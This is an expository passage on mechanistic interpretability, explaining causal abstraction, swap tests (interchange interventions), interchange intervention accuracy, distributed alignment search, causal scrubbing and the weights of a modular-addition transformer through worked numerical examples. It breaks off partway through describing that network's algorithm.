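# From weights, features and attribution graphs to testable causal models of neural networks

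## Causal models of a network and the swap test that checks them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine a network's weights and internal activity and try to describe what they find as an algorithm that a person can follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, in the sense that they can read and change every number in it. But those facts amount to millions or billions of multiplications, which give people very little understanding. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description and then check whether it is true of the network.

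The swap test is one way to check whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and compares the resulting answer with the answer the algorithm would give after the same change.

### What is inside the network

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding, and each layer adds its results to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over other positions (in most language models only earlier ones) and adds a weighted mix of information from them. The multilayer perceptron,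 or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's most probable next token. An activation is any of these internal numbers or vectors on a given input.

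Single neurons often help represent several concepts at once, so researchers look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses an activation vector in terms of a larger set of directions, called sparse dictionary features. Its encoder maps the *n* numbers of the activation to *k* numbers, one per feature, with *k* far larger than *n*, and its decoder maps them back. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the *k* numbers, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. In practice, the features only approximate the activation.

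A transcoder has a similar structure, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output. It can replace that layer, using a few active features instead of many neurons.

### Causal models, alignments and swaps

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Those mechanisms then compute the values of the variables downstream.

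Like an algorithm, a neural network can be described as a causal model. Each neuron is a real-valued variable, and its weights and nonlinear function are its mechanism. A researcher can therefore write the proposed algorithm as one causal model, the high-level model, and treat the network as another, the low-level model. To compare them, the researcher needs an alignment, which specifies which part of the network carries each high-level variable and how that part's activations map to the variable's values.

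Geiger and colleagues build the map by running the network on an input and pairing the part's state with the variable's value in the high-level model on the same input. If two inputs put the part in the same state but give the variable different values, no single value fits that state, and the alignment can be rejected without a swap.

An interchange intervention uses a base input and a source input. The researcher runs the network on the source input, records the state of the chosen part, and then runs the network on the base input with that part set to the recorded state. This operation is also called activation patching. Because the recorded state comes from a real run, the map always assigns it a value, whereas it might assign none to a number the researcher made up. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise treats restricting to values that arise in the model as the more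 natural choice for neural networks.

### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that receives three integers from 0 to 9, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = *a* + *b* and then S + *c*. Measuring accuracy cannot test this hypothesis, because a network that computed *b* + *c* first, or added all three at once, would give the same answers.

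Suppose the researcher aligns S with a location L in the network. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6).

- On the base input S is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 6.
- On the source input S is 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 15.
- Setting S to 9 in the high-level model while *c* stays at 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12.

The predicted output, 12, is not the correct answer to either input. The researcher copies the state at L from the source run into the base run. If the network then outputs 12, the hypothesis passes this swap.

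An output of 6 refutes the hypothesis, at least for this location. Geiger and colleagues give a small network in which this happens. Its first hidden unit holds *a* + *b*, the second holds *a* + *b* + *c*, and the third holds *c*. The output depends only on the second unit, so the network doesn't use the first, even though it holds the right partial sum on every input. On the base input the units hold 3, 6 and 3. Copying the first unit's value from the source run changes them to 9, 6 and 3, and the output is still 6.

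Passing one swap proves less than it may seem to. Each number in (4, 5, 6) exceeds its counterpart in (1, 2, 3) by three, so any location that carried the sum of two inputs, whichever two, would also produce 12. A source input of (4, 7, 9) separates the cases, as simple arithmetic shows:

| What location L carries into the output | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
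| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | 9 | 11 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 20 |

For this reason, the full hypothesis holds only if every pair of inputs gives the predicted answer. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. A complete check also covers the location that carries *c*.

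*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports the same kind of swap in a large language model that also processes images. In one example, the state after the first step of a small program is 2 on the base input, and the second step adds three. On the source input, the state after the first step is 12 and the final answer is 11. If the copied activation carried the state and the network used it in the second step, the answer would be 12 + 3 = 15. An answer of 11 would mean that the copy had brought over the finished source answer. The experiment covered 16 pairs at eight layers and three positions, and no swap produced the answer expected if the copied activation carried the state. This counts against every alignment tried, but each one placed the state in the activation of a single token at a single layer, so the test could have missed a state spread over several tokens.

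### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the share that they pass. In plain notation:

IIA = (number of swaps after which N(b, L ← s) = H(b, V ← s)) ÷ (number of swaps run)

Here N(b, L ← s) is the network's output on base input b with location L set to its state on source input s, and H(b, V ← s) is the high-level model's output on b with variable V set to its value on s. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

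A location with no causal role can still score above zero. In the three-unit network above, swapping the first unit never changes the output, but the output still agrees with the high-level model whenever base and source have the same *a* + *b*. This is true of 6.7 percent of all input pairs, so the first unit has an IIA of 0.067. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues computed the success rates in their 2021 experiments only from swaps that should change the answer. This baseline score is much higher when there are only two possible answers. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. A high-level model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object scored between 0.49 and 0.55,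 which is chance level. A model with one variable for the equality of each pair scored 1.00.

The choice of variable also affects the result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, follows a published algorithm for completing a sentence with whichever of two names has not been repeated. Swapping the heads that write the answer gave an IIA of 0.995, but swapping the heads one step earlier, which carry the algorithm's intermediate variable, gave 0.645. The high figure is weak evidence for the algorithm, because heads that write the answer will pass under almost any account of how the network found it.

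A similar caution applies to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which replaced the whole residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction and counted how often the output followed the source input. The score was 0 in layers 0 to 2 and reached 0.92 to 0.98 at the best layer in the larger models. This shows by which layer the answer has reached that position, but not how the network computed it. IIA compares only final outputs, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes, and a wrong model can sometimes score well.

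A failed swap is evidence against the algorithm and the alignment together, so either could be at fault. Geiger, Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are *h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂. It answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The swap test aligns the first input's truth value with *h*₁ and uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The high-level model predicts "true", since the swap makes both values true. In the network, the swap changes *h*₁ to 0.60 and leaves *h*₂ at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false".

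The algorithm is still the right one. The hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. When the researcher undoes this rotation and swaps along the new axes, every swap succeeds. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent.

### What a pattern leaves open

Much interpretability work starts instead with a pattern noticed in the weights or activations. "This direction is periodic" and "this feature fires on Texas" are typical findings. Neither can yet pass or fail a swap test, because neither specifies what the output must be after a swap.

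A researcher could copy the Texas feature's activation from a prompt about Texas into a prompt that asks for the capital of California. The network might then answer "Austin" or still answer "Sacramento", and the finding is compatible with both. It becomes testable once the researcher adds a variable, an alignment and a mechanism. The variable could be the state under discussion, with Texas and California among its values. The alignment is the claim that this feature, perhaps together with others, carries the variable, and the mechanism is the claim that the answer is the capital of that state. If these claims are right, the answer must change to "Austin". If the feature only registers that the word "Texas" has appeared, the answer should stay "Sacramento".

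Suppose the activation along a direction repeats whenever an input number rises by five. The network may be using the remainder after division by five, or it may carry the pattern without ever using it. If it uses the remainder, copying the state for input 7 into a run on input 4 should make the later layers proceed with a remainder of 2 instead of 4. To test this, the researcher also needs a rule that predicts the output from the remainder, so that the prediction can be compared with the network's output.

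### Probing and ablation

Researchers also use two older methods to look for information inside a network. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In the three-unit network, a probe on the first unit would recover *a* + *b* without error, although the swap there has no effect.

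The difference also shows up in a trained language model. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer, to judge whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and it scored 88.5 percent on a deliberately hard test. One variable in their high-level model was the logical relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases, such as "bread" and "fresh bread". Probes recovered this relation at nearly every location tested. Geiger and colleagues also ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples and found only a few locations where the relation affected the answer. The best alignment placed the variable in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object noun phrase, and even there the high-level model held only on a subset of the examples.

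Ablation tests whether a network uses a component. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, its average, noise or a value from an unrelated input, and checks whether the network's behaviour suffers. Setting the first unit of the three-unit network to zero leaves the output at 6, so ablation shows that the unit is idle, which a probe would miss. But when a component does matter, ablation cannot establish its role. Geiger and colleagues express this by writing ablation as a causal model whose only intermediate variable is a switch that records whether the component is intact. No variable represents the concept or its values.

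In another of the 2021 examples, a network adds four numbers through two units, one holding the sum of the first pair and the other the sum of the second pair. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units hold 7. Setting either to zero lowers the output from 14 to 7, so ablation doesn't distinguish them. Integrated gradients, a method that scores each unit's contribution to the output, also gives both units 7. A swap does distinguish them. With (8, 1, 6, 6) as the source input, copying the first unit's value gives 9 + 7 = 16, and copying the second's gives 7 + 12 = 19. A researcher who thought the first unit held the second pair's sum would have predicted 19 from copying it, but the output is 16.

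The size of the piece that the researcher copies limits what an interchange can show. Replacing the whole residual stream at one position shows where a causally important state is, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) puts it, but not which feature within that state matters. To claim that one variable has a particular role, the researcher has to copy only the part of the state that carries it and leave the rest as the base input produced it.

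## Writing an observation down as a causal model

The claim about the Texas feature needed a variable, an alignment and a mechanism before a swap could support or refute it. For a full test, the researcher also has to list the values the variable can take, state the domain (the inputs for which the claim is supposed to hold) and work out which output the high-level model predicts for each swap, and observing the feature provides little of this information.

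| Part | Known from watching the Texas feature | Added by the researcher | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Activity goes up on text about Texas | The activity stands for the state under discussion | It stands for something that goes along with this, such as the word "Texas" |
| Values | On and off | The other states, and what "off" means | The set is only "Texas" and "not Texas", so California has no value of its own |
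| Mechanism | Nothing | The answer is the capital of the state | The network uses the state in some other way |
| Alignment | One place where the information is present | This place carries the whole variable, and each activation maps to one value | Other features carry part of the variable, so a swap changes only half of it |
| Domain | The prompts the researcher happened to try | The full set of inputs that the claim covers | A claim about questions on capitals passes for a claim about all text on Texas |
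| Predicted outputs | The outputs on ordinary inputs | The output after each swap | A rival model predicts the same outputs |

The researcher can work out the predicted outputs from the other five entries without access to the network, and can therefore write them down before the experiment.

### Four models of one behaviour

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, worked this way with Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 percent of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly:

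- A yes/no variable records whether the price is above the lower bound. The output step checks the upper bound itself.
- Two yes/no variables record whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true.
- A variable holds the midpoint between the bounds. The answer is yes if the price lies no further from the midpoint than half the width of the interval.
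- A variable holds the interval as a whole, and the output step checks whether the price falls inside it.

Alpaca's accuracy cannot distinguish between these causal models. Across the layers and token positions that Wu and colleagues tested, the best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.90 for the lower-bound model, 0.86 for the two-bound model, 0.70 for the midpoint model and 0.72 for the interval model. Random alignments scored about 0.50 on the first two models and 0.60 on the other two, so the boundary models exceeded their baseline by much more than the midpoint and interval models did.

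The lower-bound model is the two-bound model with one variable left out, so it is a weaker hypothesis, and its IIA of 0.90 doesn't make it the better account. Wu and colleagues found that aligning several variables at once is harder. They also point out that a search can only find support for causal models that somebody has thought of. Even with an IIA of 100 percent, another abstraction could also be correct.

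They limited the domain to intervals between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. To test whether an alignment would carry over to new inputs, they learned one with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49. It scored 0.94 with those bounds and 0.95 with the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. A variable that recorded only whether the price exceeded 5.49 should have failed on the second pair, so the result supports the more general variable, "above whatever lower bound the prompt gives".

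### Wrong mechanisms and missing domains

A causal model can have the right variables and combine them wrongly. In the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects, the model has one variable for the equality of each pair. The correct rule is "say yes if the two variables have the same value". The rule "say yes if both pairs are equal" gives a different answer only when both pairs are unequal. If every input the researcher collects contains at least one equal pair, the two rules give the same answers on all the data.

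A swap can distinguish the two rules. Let the base input be (A, A, B, C), whose first pair is equal, and the source input be (A, B, C, C), whose first pair is unequal. Copying the first variable from the source run into the base run makes both variables false. The correct rule then gives yes and the rival rule gives no. The researcher must already have committed to one rule to know which output counts as a pass.

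An unstated domain causes a different problem. Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand for this same task. In a simplified form with one number per object, and with their small constant set to 0.01, the network computes

||a − b| − |c − d|| − 0.99|a − b| − 0.99|c − d|

and answers that the relations differ if the result is positive. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the causal model with two equality variables describes this network exactly. But on the input (300, 0, 1, 0) both pairs are unequal, so the relations are the same, and yet the result is 299 − 297.99 = 1.01. The network gives the wrong answer. Simple algebra shows that this happens whenever both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other. Without a stated domain, researchers who disagree about this causal model may just have tested different inputs.

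### Three ways to discard detail

A high-level model is useful because it leaves things out. Geiger and colleagues describe three operations that do this:

- Marginalization removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects.
- Variable merge turns several variables into one, whose value is the combination of theirs.
- Value merge treats several values of one variable as the same value.

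They prove that every alignment amounts to a marginalization, then a variable merge, then a value merge. An alignment assigns each part of the network to one high-level variable or to none. Dropping the unassigned parts is a marginalization, grouping the parts that share a high-level variable is a variable merge, and mapping each group's activations to the variable's values is a value merge. When a swap fails, the researcher can undo these operations one at a time to find which one introduced the error.

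The theorem covers how to write an alignment down, but a researcher can apply all three operations and still get a false model. Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If the researcher merges the two values of X and leaves Y alone, X no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3 in the high-level model.

Philosophers of causation have long asked how far to merge values. Geiger and colleagues use Stephen Yablo's (1992) example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. Saying that the crimson caused the peck is misleading, because it suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target. "Red" is the better cause because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes every shade that makes the pigeon peck and no other colour.

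Swaps can detect a variable that is too coarse, but not one that is too fine. Suppose the mechanism is "peck at any shade of red". If the researcher merges red and blue into "coloured", two states with the same high-level value lead to different behaviour, and some swap will fail. If the variable has a separate value for every shade, the model correctly predicts that changing crimson to scarlet has no effect, so it passes. The extra values make the explanation longer without making any prediction false.

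### A network that finds the larger of two numbers

Geiger and colleagues apply all three operations to a small network that takes two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs the larger. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The network has three hidden units and an output:

- *y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
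- *y*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *z* = ½(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

At most one of *y*₁ and *y*₂ is above zero, and together they add up to the absolute difference between the inputs. The third unit holds the inputs' total. The output is half the total plus half the difference, which equals the larger input. For the inputs (4, 6), the units hold 0, 2 and 10, and the output is 6.

The researcher first marginalizes *y*₃. Because *y*₃ is the sum of the two inputs, the inputs now feed the output directly, and *z* = ½(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *x*₁ + *x*₂).

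The variable merge then joins *y*₁ and *y*₂ into a variable Y, whose value is a pair of numbers. On (4, 6), Y is (0, 2).

Finally, the value merge reduces these pairs to two values, "yes" if *x*₁ is at least *x*₂ and "no" otherwise. A pair counts as "yes" when *y*₂ is zero. (Geiger and colleagues write the condition as *y*₁ ≥ 0, but this holds for every input because ReLU never gives a negative number.) The finished model computes the yes-or-no value from *x*₁ and *x*₂, then outputs *x*₁ for "yes" and *x*₂ for "no".

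This model is easy to understand and correct on every input. Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails the swap test. Suppose the base input is (4, 6) and the source input is (5, 1). Y is "yes" on the source input, so after the swap the high-level model selects the first base number and predicts 4. In the network, the source run has *y*₁ = 4 and *y*₂ = 0. Copying these into the base run, where *y*₃ is 10, gives ½(4 + 0 + 10) = 7. The input (7, 3) produces exactly these three hidden values, so the strange output does not come from a strange internal state.

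The causal model fails on every swap that changes the hidden units. After a swap, the network outputs half the source gap plus half the base total. This equals the selected base number only if *x*₁ − *x*₂ is the same on both inputs, and then the swap leaves the hidden units unchanged. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 9, the model is right on every input but passes about 7.5 percent of swaps.

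Undoing the operations in turn locates the error. Before the value merge, the model predicts ½(4 + 0 + 4 + 6) = 7, which agrees with the network, so the first two operations did not cause the error. The yes/no variable is too coarse because it discards the size of the gap, on which the output depends. The pair (*y*₁, *y*₂) is finer than necessary because (4, 0) and (0, 4) always have the same effect. The proportional variable is the gap itself, *g* = *y*₁ + *y*₂, with the mechanism *z* = ½(*g* + *x*₁ + *x*₂). This model passes every swap of the two units. It also describes a different algorithm, which averages the total and the gap instead of selecting one of the inputs.

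### Searching for the alignment

In the ReLU network, the researcher can see from the weights which units to group. This is rarely possible in a trained network, so researchers usually tested groups of neurons one by one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a researcher who tests the wrong groups may miss causal structure that is there. DAS, which learns rotations like the one in the AND network, turns the search into a training problem. It starts from a finished high-level model and proceeds as follows.

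1. The researcher picks a vector of activations, such as one layer at one token position, and decides how many dimensions, *k*, the variable should occupy.
2. An orthogonal matrix R, whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length one (an orthonormal set), rotates the vector into new coordinates. The first *k* of them belong to the variable.
3. The researcher runs the network on the base and source inputs, rotates both vectors, replaces the first *k* base coordinates with the source ones, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
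4. A loss measures how far the network's output is from the output that the high-level model gives after the same swap. Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives little probability to the predicted answer, and add it up over many swaps.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss.

If Q is the matrix whose columns are the *k* chosen directions, the third step amounts to

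h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

QQᵀ projects the difference onto the chosen subspace, so the part of the activation perpendicular to that subspace keeps its value from the base input.

In the AND network, the direction for the first input is (0.94, 0.34). With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source, the hidden vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.94, 0.34), and the network answers "false" to both. The source vector's component along the chosen direction is larger than the base vector's by 1, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base vector and gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, which is over the threshold of 1.8, so the network answers "true". The high-level model predicts this, since the first truth value now comes from the source and the second from the base, and both are true. Copying the whole hidden vector would have given the source's answer, "false".

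DAS only chooses directions. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so DAS cannot train the network to implement the algorithm or correct a wrong high-level model. For the network that compares two pairs, DAS produced the IIA of 1.00, while the best group of neurons found by exhaustive search reached 0.60. These figures come from the swaps used to train R, so they show that such directions exist but are weaker evidence of how well the alignment works on new swaps. A good alignment also becomes easier to find as the space grows, and in very wide layers DAS scored above chance even on an untrained network.

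The researcher still has to choose the layer and *k*. Wu and colleagues removed the need to choose *k* with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation. In Alpaca, the variables it could align took up only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions.

A causal model can also score perfectly and still be wrong about when the network computes something. Geiger and colleagues tested a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence entails another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth of twelve layers. They then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for entailment, and it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98 for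 the first word. The subspace stored "taxi" and "car", and the network presumably compared them later. Treating the subspace as an entailment variable therefore gives correct predictions for the output, but doesn't show that the ninth layer already holds the relation. In the same check on the network that compares pairs, the identity of the first object scored 0.50 to 0.51, which is chance, so that network does seem to store equality itself.

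DAS allows only rotations, and this restriction is part of the hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that if the map between activations and variables can be any invertible function, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The paper gives the example of a circuit for comparing two pairs. One unit records whether the first pair is equal, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No unit records whether the second pair is equal, but this can be recovered because the second pair is equal exactly when the two units agree. A permissive enough map can therefore still count the circuit as implementing the two-step algorithm, which checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. To set one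 variable of that algorithm, the researcher has to rewrite the mechanisms of both units. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as implementation in a minimal sense but doubt that it explains much, since such a map gives little reason to expect the algorithm to predict behaviour on new inputs.

### Measuring a partial fit

IIA is one way to score a model that passes only some swaps. Geiger and colleagues define a more general score, approximate abstraction. To compute it, the researcher chooses a similarity measure to compare the two models' results after an intervention, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the similarities into one number. For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, the distribution usually gives equal weight to every pair of base and source inputs, and the statistic is the average.

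The choices can matter more than the model. Geiger and colleagues consider a system that adds two whole numbers and a high-level model that works only in tens. It rounds each number down to a multiple of ten and adds the results. The comparison is with the true sum, also rounded down. The model is right when the last digits add up to less than ten and is otherwise off by ten. If all last digits are equally likely, an error occurs in 45 of 100 cases, and Geiger and colleagues give the average error as 4.5. The same facts yield other scores:

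| Similarity | Distribution | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| size of the error | all last digits equally likely | average | 4.5 |
| size of the error | all last digits equally likely | maximum | 10 |
| exact match | all last digits equally likely | average | 0.55 |
| exact match | only last digits from 0 to 4 | average | 1.00 |

In the last row, a model that leaves out carrying altogether gets a perfect score. A researcher who gathers inputs without thinking about the domain can choose that row's input distribution by accident. Using the maximum error instead of the average, as Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019, protects against rare failures that an average hides, but for a large language model it would usually show only that the causal model fails on some input.

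### Causal scrubbing

Many published claims about networks describe a circuit, for example one in which one head finds an earlier word, another copies it and the rest of the network doesn't matter. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, offers a different way to make such a claim precise. It treats an interpretation as a statement about which activations a researcher can exchange without affecting the network's behaviour. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the hypothesis being tested as a claim about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it.

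The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. For each part, they draw another input on which the corresponding node has the same value, and replace the part's activation with its activation on that input. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

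For example, suppose the ReLU network's reference input is (4, 6), with output 6, and the hypothesis is that *y*₁ and *y*₂ together carry the gap between *x*₁ and *x*₂ while *y*₃ carries their total. The researcher can take *y*₁ and *y*₂ from (5, 3), which also has a gap of 2, and *y*₃ from (1, 9), which also has a total of 10. The output is ½(2 + 0 + 10) = 6, as the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is instead that *y*₁ and *y*₂ together carry only whether *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the researcher may take them from (1, 5), where *x*₁ is also less than *x*₂. With *y*₃ still at 10, the output becomes ½(0 + 4 + 10) = 7, so this hypothesis fails.

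A scrubbing hypothesis must account for the whole network. Marginalizing *y*₃ was harmless in the swap test because the unit kept computing the base total. In a scrubbing hypothesis, leaving *y*₃ out amounts to claiming that it is irrelevant. Its value might then be taken from (1, 2), and the output would drop to ½(0 + 2 + 3) = 2.5.

The swap test is stricter about mechanisms than scrubbing is. The two rules for comparing pairs use the same two variables, so they permit the same replacements, and scrubbing gives them the same score on inputs where at least one pair is equal. The swap test requires the researcher to predict the new output after a swap. When a swap makes both variables false, the two rules predict different outputs, so the test distinguishes them.

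Neither format favours a short explanation over a long one. A hypothesis in which every part of the network carries the entire input passes scrubbing trivially, because no other input has the same value and so there are no other activations to swap in. A high-level model that copies the network unit by unit also passes every swap, because it leaves out no detail. The tests can only show when an explanation leaves out too much, so the researcher has to decide how much detail to give up.

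## What the weights of a modular-addition network show

Researchers usually have to search for an alignment because a trained network's weights are too hard to read. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) managed to read them in one small case, a transformer they trained on modular addition. They used trigonometry to work out its algorithm from patterns in its weights and activations, and tested their account with ablations, but they did not swap activations between inputs.

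### The task and the network

The network's task is addition modulo 113. It receives two whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 60 and 70 sum to 130, so the answer is 17. The input consists of three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 61 comes after 60.

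The transformer has one layer, embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons with the ReLU function. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. A lookup table of the training pairs could not have answered the unseen ones, so by then the network must have contained some general method.

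### Periodic weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the embedding. Each of its 128 coordinates is a function of the input number, and a Fourier transform expresses that function as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency *k* completes *k* full cycles as the number runs from 0 to 112. There are 56 frequencies to consider, because at whole numbers a wave of frequency 113 − *k* matches one of frequency *k*, apart from the sign of the sine.

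A Fourier transform can write any function of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, so the evidence is that the embedding needed so few waves. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a non-negligible size in the embedding. Five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, reappeared in later parts of the network and are its key frequencies.

The attention weights and the MLP neurons were periodic too. For example, one head's attention to the first number oscillated at frequency 35, and the first MLP neuron at frequency 42. The logits depend on both inputs, so Nanda and colleagues described them with products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. Only 20 of the 12,769 components had a significant size. These were the four products of a sine or cosine in *a* with a sine or cosine in *b* of the same frequency, for each of the five key frequencies.

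### Ten directions

Nanda and colleagues next studied how the network gets from the MLP neurons to the logits. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the final matrix gives a single matrix with 113 rows, one per possible answer, and 512 columns, one per neuron. They took a Fourier transform along the answers and found that one sine and one cosine at each of the five key frequencies reproduced the matrix with an error under 0.55 percent of its norm.

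Each of these ten waves is paired with one direction in the space of the 512 neurons, so the matrix has a rank of about 10, and the neurons influence the answer through only about ten numbers. This follows from the weights alone, so it holds for every input. This analysis leaves out the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP, which Nanda and colleagues ignored because removing it did not change the accuracy.

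To see what the ten numbers are, they ran the network on all pairs of inputs and measured the neurons' activity along each direction. Let *w*ₖ stand for 2π*k*/113, the angle by which a wave of frequency *k* advances from one whole number to the next. The direction for the cosine at frequency 14 gave

44.6 cos(*w*₁₄*a*) cos(*w*₁₄*b*) − 43.6 sin(*w*₁₄*a*) sin(*w*₁₄*b*).

The two coefficients are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, so the expression is approximately 44.1 cos(*w*₁₄(*a* + *b*)). If both had been positive, it would have been the cosine of the difference, *a* − *b*. For each of the ten directions, a single sine or cosine of the sum explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance.

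### Neurons and attention heads

These measurements describe the MLP's output, but not how the network forms the products. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency, which allows products of two waves but not of three. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the polynomial explained more than 85 percent of the variance. When these neurons are grouped by frequency, each group writes to the logits only at its own frequency. The 44 neurons of frequency 14, for instance, have non-negligible output weights only for the sine and cosine at that frequency.

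Some of the multiplication already happens in the attention heads. At the equals sign, a head pays almost no attention to the equals sign itself, so its weights on the two numbers add up to about one. If A is its weight on *a*, the head outputs A·V(*a*) + (1 − A)·V(*b*), where V is the information that it copies from a number. In each head, A is close to

0.5 + α(cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*)) + β(sin(*wa*) − sin(*wb*))

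at a single frequency, with constants α and β that differ between heads. In the heads at frequencies 35 and 52, V consists mostly of waves at the same frequency, so multiplying A by V produces the required products.

The other two heads both follow frequency 42, but with opposite signs. Their weights on *a* add up to one and they copy nearly the same information, so together they output

A·V(*a*) + (1 − A)·V(*b*) + (1 − A)·V(*a*) + A·V(*b*) = V(*a*) + V(*b*).

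The periodic attention weights cancel, leaving an amplified copy of the two embeddings at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network needs this amplification because weight decay keeps the embeddings small. These heads don't multiply waves at frequency 42, although a researcher who saw only the attention weights could easily have concluded that they do. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come mainly from the ReLU step in the MLP. The fitted polynomials describe the neurons' outputs but don't explain how ReLU produces them.

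### The algorithm

Two identities connect these findings to addition:

- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For each key frequency, the proposed algorithm then runs as follows.

1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these and combine the products into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)).
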